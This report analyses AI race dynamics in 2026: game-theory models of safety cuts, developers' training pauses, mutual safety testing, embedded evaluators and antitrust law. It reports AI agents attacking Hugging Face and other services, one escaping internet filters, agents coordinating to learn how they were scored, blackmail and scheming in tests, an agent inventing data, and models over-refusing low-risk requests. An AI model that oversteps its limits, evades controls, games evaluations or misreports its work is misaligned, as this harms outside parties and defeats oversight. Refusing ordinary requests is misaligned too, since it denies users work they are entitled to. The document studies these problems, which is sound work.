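Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that two teams with *m* = 1 and *e* = 1 both have a safety level of 0.8. If one of them cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from the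 cut. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

For any number of teams, the gain from a small cut is proportional to *s* × *e* / *m* and the cost to 1/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five teams an 80 per cent risk. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by lowering its safety level. If *e* falls to 0.4, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but five teams still run a 50 per cent risk. A larger *m* also makes the race safer, because skill then mostly decides the winner and lowering safety gains a team little.

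The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *m* = 1.

| Risk of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.4 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| **Only their own** | 67% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| **Everyone's** | 67% | 35% | 83% | 60% |

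A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.4 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.25. The second team could overtake it only by going below 0.15, and winning at that level would be worth less than 0.15. Letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would have a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

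By this reasoning, the AI industry of 2026 is in a dangerous position. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and they can judge one another's progress from published test results.

### How well the model fits AI companies

Later research disputes the result about information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in races where rivalry is intense and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. In any case, developers could not easily hide their capabilities while selling their models.

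*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the disaster in the Oxford model is equally bad for every team. That assumption makes sense for a catastrophe that threatens everyone, but a smaller accident may mainly hurt the company that causes it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, embarrassed OpenAI far more than its rivals. Zuckerberg's argument that companies already have reason to be careful applies best to accidents of this kind.

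Another assumption of the model is that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a finish line speculative and suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a developer that loses its lead can win it back, so it loses less by delaying. It would still have a reason to hurry if its rivals were close behind.

Askell and colleagues link trust, one of their five conditions for cooperation, to how close a race is. If two developers are almost level, each gains more by going fast while the other is careful, so each has more reason to doubt the other's promise. Different beliefs about risk can also weaken trust. A developer that thinks AI is fairly safe sees little danger in going fast, so its more worried rivals will expect it to do so and will also fear the consequences more.

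Trust can also build on itself or collapse, because a company that sees a rival trust it more, or less, has reason to respond in kind. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which can stop a misunderstanding from ending cooperation. For example, a rival that releases a model during another company's pause may be taking advantage of the pause, or may have set the release date months earlier.

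### Stopping when a rival can see it

Teams in the Oxford model choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to one another. Real developers can watch what their rivals do, and their leaders say those actions would affect their own decisions. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

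Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and try to explain the difficulty. They model two firms, each of which improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. Improving the more advanced technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose the firms are equally advanced, and one more month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival paused. If that month carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk exceeds 3 per cent, it would rather stop if its rival stops too.

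If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice. The rival would then be running the risk alone for a gain that no longer justifies it, so it stops too. In this model, competition does not have to end in disaster, even without a contract. But the stopping point may not be safe enough for the public, because the firms consider only their own lost profits. They also go at least as far as a monopolist would.

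The result changes if firms learn late that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to respond to a stop in time. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Under certain conditions, how far they overshoot the safe stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Cutting that delay from six months to one month would then reduce this upper limit to about a sixth.

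Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster even when both are sensible. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Embedded evaluators could therefore help a great deal if they reported a slowdown quickly, but less if every company treated their reports as a reason to wait.

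Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps. The unsafe option increased a player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

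Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups in their experiment, although they had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The 338 participants in the main analysis were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make people less careful.

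The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced these last results, and volunteers playing a short game are very different from a company with a board and safety staff. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the worst AI accidents could hurt everyone. Still, the results suggest that a developer that pauses alone and falls behind may be less careful when it starts again.

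### Two promises that depended on rivals

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter to avoid racing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Askell and colleagues). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

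In the Oxford model, this would take one team out of the race. When *m* = 1, *e* = 1 and no team's capability is known, going from five teams to four reduces the risk from 80 to 75 per cent, and going from two to one ends the race. OpenAI would also have to dislike losing much less than most companies do.

The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have to make that estimate about a rival, decide the rival shared its values, and accept that OpenAI itself was not about to succeed first. When several companies are within months of one another, each can reasonably think it will be first. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing at the end of 2026, although both were warning about AI that could improve itself.

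Anthropic originally pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

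This is close to how the leader behaves in the Oxford model, where it chooses complete safety only if its lead is large enough. A serious argument for this approach is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the most capable models will come from the less careful ones. However, if leads rarely exceed a few months, Anthropic may seldom have one that it considers significant, and it decides for itself what counts as significant.

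Tech Trenches criticised Anthropic's promise to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, arguing that one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to slow down. This objection may be too strong, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm stops when it sees its rival stop. But if every developer promised only to slow down after its rivals did, none would slow down first.

### The pauses of 2026

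Developers slowed some of their work in 2026, though no law or agreement with a rival required it. The table lists the main pauses and delays in the order they became public.

| Public in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
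| **31 August** | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| **By 25 September** | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions |
| **28 September** | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests |
| **30 November** | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

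OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused such training for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run restarted on 28 August.

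Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its most dangerous functions. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber risk. The pause may have given engineers time to strengthen their controls, but it did not delay OpenAI's new flagship for long. METR independently investigated what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, but that investigation did not check whether OpenAI had really stopped training.

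Anthropic's pause at the end of August covered its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, so other training could continue. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that some of its leaders had signed the employees' statement on pacing, and it promised to say more about its own contribution within weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

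OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Both explanations can be true, because a new failure is more alarming after several others.

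The pause did not cover less capable models, and OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which it alone would judge. The competitive harm that Altman and Brockman later described is plausible for a company that makes its money from having the best models. Altman had already made another sacrifice before this pause. Berkowitz reports him saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which would be easier as a private company.

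A few days after the pause, news came that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI had kept to the planned October release, it would have knowingly sold a model that might do things users had not allowed. Shelving the model was a sacrifice, but OpenAI also avoided the lawsuits and lost customers that a faulty product could bring.

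Two other delays affected releases rather than training. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, which shows that a company can use its own caution to argue against coordination.

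### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different because, he said, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend.

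Anthropic moved some of its effort to safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Some of this work also helps the company commercially, since anyone who stole its models could use them to compete with it.

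Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed on 9 November. Anthropic did hold back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

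A six-week delay, which Amodei called substantial, would use up half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining major stock indexes, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

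Anthropic is still progressing much faster than it used to. METR, which Anthropic invited to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a company could make no progress for six weeks of the year and still make almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

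Anthropic's other new restraint, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, would probably not gain much time either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The waits gain so little because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can speed up its own development, but Lifland's separate calculation also gave a delay of weeks or months.

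### Could outsiders check?

So far, outsiders know about these pauses mostly from the companies. A prospectus filed on 26 October supports Anthropic's account of its training delay, which it says lasted "more than a month". But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start.

Checking a pause is difficult because developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models, study old ones and serve customers. An inspector outside a busy data centre cannot tell whether training has stopped. Looking at the code would help, but it could expose the company's most valuable secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses the same problem between states. When harmless and dangerous uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more, and if those uses are also closely connected, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets. *The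 Manhattan Trap* argues that states should accept this risk because a treaty on superintelligence would be worth so much to them. A company may not accept it if its secrets could reach a rival.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests a practical compromise in which an outsider sees internal records but publishes only its conclusions. An evaluator with the same access could confirm when a training run had started and whether a company had used a new model for capability research during a waiting period. The second check would require judgement because Anthropic exempts safety work, some of which may also make models more capable. Evaluators would need full access to examine such cases, and according to thezvi, companies have promised that access but not yet given it.

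### Did any rival slow down in return?

Within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of four major developers agreed that pacing was needed. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis also backed Amodei's essay. Berkowitz noted at the time that they had yet to agree on what slowing down meant. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI was soon dealing with its own training incident.

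No developer appears to have announced a pause because a rival had paused. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed its own failures, and it would have had reason to repair its controls even without competitors. Anthropic paused some training two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause, but it had also had its own incidents. Anthropic's November delay came closer to voluntary restraint because no accident forced it, but Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on what anyone else did. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing common limits on AI, not by matching the delay.

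Pauses after accidents show that a developer will stop when continuing looks bad for it. Coordination on speed requires a developer to slow down when its own systems seem to be working and only the industry's combined speed worries it, expecting others to do the same. The pauses do not show whether a developer would do this.

The lack of a response does not prove that coordination is impossible. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, so its rival can be certain that the firm no longer poses a risk. A six-week delay gives rivals much less assurance. Rivals also had little time to respond, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the delay only among the risks to investors, and Amodei's announcement came in the month training was originally due to start. A public promise to stop for longer, with dates evaluators could confirm and conditions rivals could meet, would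 be a much better test.

Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. If a rival released a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still waited, it would give up more than it did in November, when its own new models had just gone on sale.

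## Whether rivals test each other's systems and report their incidents

A developer that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are being careful too, but during the pauses of 2026 developers mostly had to take each other's word for it. Companies could learn more by testing each other's models, giving access to outsiders who report what they find, and disclosing their accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest with this, starting with an experiment in the summer of 2025.

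### The 2025 exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other was already selling. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

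Neither company had to share much with the other. Each tested the other's models through its public API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings.

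Anthropic mainly wanted to see what the models would do in tempting or high-stakes situations. One of its own models played the user and invented the scenarios, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. In one scenario, the simulated user posed as a wealth manager who wanted more fee income. GPT-4.1 proposed moving a 68-year-old widow's savings into riskier investments, which would have roughly tripled her fees, although she had said she worried about volatility.

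OpenAI tested whether Claude followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks and made up facts. It also looked for scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one of 13 staged tasks, the testers gave a model an impossible programming job and checked whether it would claim to have finished.

| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing requests that carried little risk** | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
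| **Blackmail in fictional scenarios** | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| **Keeping a password secret** | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| **Declining to answer factual questions** | OpenAI | Claude models in up to 70% of cases |
| **Scheming, in 13 tasks run 100 times each** | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |

The most worrying results were for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When a test's background instructions encouraged it, both often helped with plainly criminal tasks, including planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In extreme cases they encouraged users who seemed delusional.

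Claude's 70 per cent refusal rate is harder to judge. The models could not search the web, and declining to answer helped them avoid many false statements but also made them less useful. On one set of questions, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Claude, but the ratio of right to wrong was roughly the same.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude was best at keeping to its original instructions when a user tried to override them. Neither company had a commercial reason to publish results that favoured its rival, which makes the reports more credible.

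Both companies also warned against precise comparisons, partly because each had designed its tests around its own models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic's testing software was suited to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked Claude's politer refusals as failures. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on one test of jailbreaks. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

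It is unclear how much either company changed its models because of the exercise. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much better on sycophancy, false statements and misuse. But it launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched work it was already doing. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and it had changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. It did not attribute these improvements to OpenAI's tests. The clearest benefit was that each company found weaknesses in its testing methods by trying them on unfamiliar models.

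Anthropic expected joint work with rivals to remain a small part of its testing because it takes a lot of organising. It preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them. OpenAI thought common testing tools would make future joint tests easier, and that government institutes could help provide them.

### A quarrel over access

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before their publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service.

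OpenAI replied that the decision was disappointing and that comparing rival models was standard industry practice. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models' coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception is difficult to apply. A company that gives a rival's model 500 programming problems learns both whether the model writes insecure code and how good its own next product has to be. A company that depends on a rival's permission can also lose that permission during a commercial dispute. Even so, the quarrel did not stop the joint publication four weeks later. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the occasion to call for more testing between rivals (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

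### Plans for more mutual testing

The two companies later tried to formalize mutual testing. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement before that year's run of cybersecurity incidents. Lawyers for both sides had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the article. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data.

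Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the negotiations as ongoing in September, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) notes that nobody had presented the pact as complete. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's word "neared" fits an abandoned deal better than one still under negotiation, and neither company appears to have announced an agreement since.

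The proposed contract had a more basic weakness, because it excluded unreleased models. A tester could therefore help fix a serious fault only after the product was on sale.

Elon Musk wants rival AI companies to test each other's models before release. In July 2026 he suggested that the leading companies review one another's models and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, with the government intervening only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He repeated the idea at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, this time naming xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and said he wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to join them. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he compared the present system to students marking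 their own homework. He admitted that his rivals had not accepted the proposal.

Competitors would be skilled and highly motivated testers, but they would not be impartial. A company could exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's launch, or use the test to learn what performance it had to beat. The tested company would also need some protection against distillation. A promise not to keep data would help only if the tested company could check it.

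Legal liability might also make companies reluctant. Musk argued that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm, because a court would have written proof that the company knew of the danger. That liability would give a rival's warning some force without a regulator, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against inviting the warning. Ehsan speculates that such concerns ended the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic.

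### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators avoid part of this problem because they do not sell a competing model. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit them to Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman matched the promise, and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions,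 but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their basic design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practice, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed.

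Most of Anthropic's evaluators will start with less. The company is creating three levels of access:

- **First level:** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- **Second level:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
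- **Third level:** Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is at this level.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had agreed on what Faculty could see. In October, Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its monitoring would catch them. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

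Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers may not learn what was withheld.

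*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, approves of the four evaluators OpenAI chose but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for much less. Access chosen to suit each assessment is narrower than an employee's, so an evaluator who can look only where the company has agreed may miss a problem that neither expected.

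Evaluators also need staff to talk to them freely. By October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni will be more careful about what they tell Apollo. METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private.

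In October, the question of who would pay for this work was still unsettled. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need a viable business model. Anthropic supplies METR's hardware and offices, and OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. Fees from developers would give evaluators a reason to be lenient, but money from elsewhere would solve only part of the problem, because the companies still choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that publishes a damaging report.

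### How the incidents of 2026 became public

Reporting an accident is harder for a company than publishing test results, because it may have harmed someone who can sue. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case:

- **11–13 July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
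- **About 21 July:** OpenAI makes its role public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research publish reports on the attack.

Ideally, a developer would notice that its agents had attacked someone, stop them, and warn the victim before telling the public. In this case, Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face in time, however willing it was, because OpenAI's monitoring had failed. Once OpenAI knew, it disclosed its role within about a day. A promise to share information about incidents therefore does little good unless a company can detect them, which the accord's layers of internal control are supposed to ensure.

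METR's investigation gave outsiders a much fuller account than a company statement would have. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them. These findings are useful to other developers because they suggest that agents in their own tests could coordinate in similar ways.

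METR could not have forced OpenAI to cooperate, but governments can demand answers when an incident affects their own services. In November, Australia reviewed another of the year's incidents, in which a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June.

Some disclosures took much longer than OpenAI's in July. The table compares four cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Who revealed it |
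|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models** | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| **Attack on a software service, attributed to OpenAI's agents** | May | 11 September | Outside researchers |
| **Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents** | 11–13 July | About 21 July | OpenAI |
| **Escape from internet restrictions by an OpenAI agent** | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

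The May attack is the most troubling of these for anyone relying on voluntary reports. The Greek news site Reporter, retelling a Wall Street Journal article, says that a group of AI researchers found evidence linking the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that it resembled the one on Hugging Face. If the researchers are right, OpenAI either missed the connection for about four months or knew and did not disclose it.

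Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July came about nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, or made it easier for Anthropic to disclose what it found, since it would not be the only company with such a problem. In September, Anthropic reported a further case it had not known about. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies also paused some training after incidents. They would have found it hard to explain those pauses without saying what had gone wrong.

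The Forum's information-sharing agreement covers models that operate without human control, so OpenAI could have used it to warn other members in July. The public does not know whether it did. According to Mint, Altman has backed a formal process for reporting significant incidents to the government. That would at least create a record that did not depend on the company choosing to share information.

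### What companies share and what they withhold

Companies are most willing to share what a competitor could find out anyway. OpenAI could have bought access to Claude and discovered many of its faults without Anthropic's help, so Anthropic lost little by relaxing a few filters. A company also loses little by sharing a test it wrote, and it benefits if others find mistakes in the test. OpenAI has volunteered some embarrassing failures from training, such as an agent that invented data after failing to retrieve the real data. Such admissions can make a company look honest, and they rarely identify anyone who could claim damages.

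The public record of incidents that affect outsiders is a biased sample, because it omits attacks that neither the victim nor the developer traced to an AI model. Companies sometimes report quickly and without obvious outside pressure, as OpenAI did in September, but the record cannot establish what share of incidents they report.

Companies guard unreleased models, model designs and training methods most closely because these determine who will be ahead next year. But outsiders often need this same information to judge a risk. For example, an evaluator checking whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people has to know how the company trained it.

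Developers' willingness to share also depends heavily on who the recipient is. The mutual-testing contract would have kept OpenAI's unreleased models from Anthropic, yet OpenAI is showing some of them to Apollo. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any ban on working for two developers at once has not stopped the organisation as a whole from working with both. If the terms of its agreements allow, METR could give each company better evidence about the other's safeguards than either has been willing to give directly.

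## Whether coordination among the largest developers is lawful and fair to competitors

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of antitrust regulators may be one reason for this limit. The largest developers could do the most for safety by agreeing with one another, but they are also best placed to use an agreement to harm smaller competitors.

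### Which agreements the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, condemning them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or limit output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

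If two developers agreed to cap the number of customers each would serve, a plaintiff would only have to prove that the agreement existed. If they opened a joint laboratory to study jailbreaks, they could defend it by showing that it improved both products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic could delay its own training by six weeks without violating it.

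Losing an antitrust case is expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Customers who proved that an agreement had cost them $100 million could recover $300 million. Even if federal officials approve of an agreement, they cannot stop private plaintiffs or a state attorney general from suing.

Congress has reduced these risks for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, including ones that test prototypes or exchange research. If the companies notify the government of their venture, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so the $300 million above would fall to $100 million. However, the act excludes agreements to restrict output.

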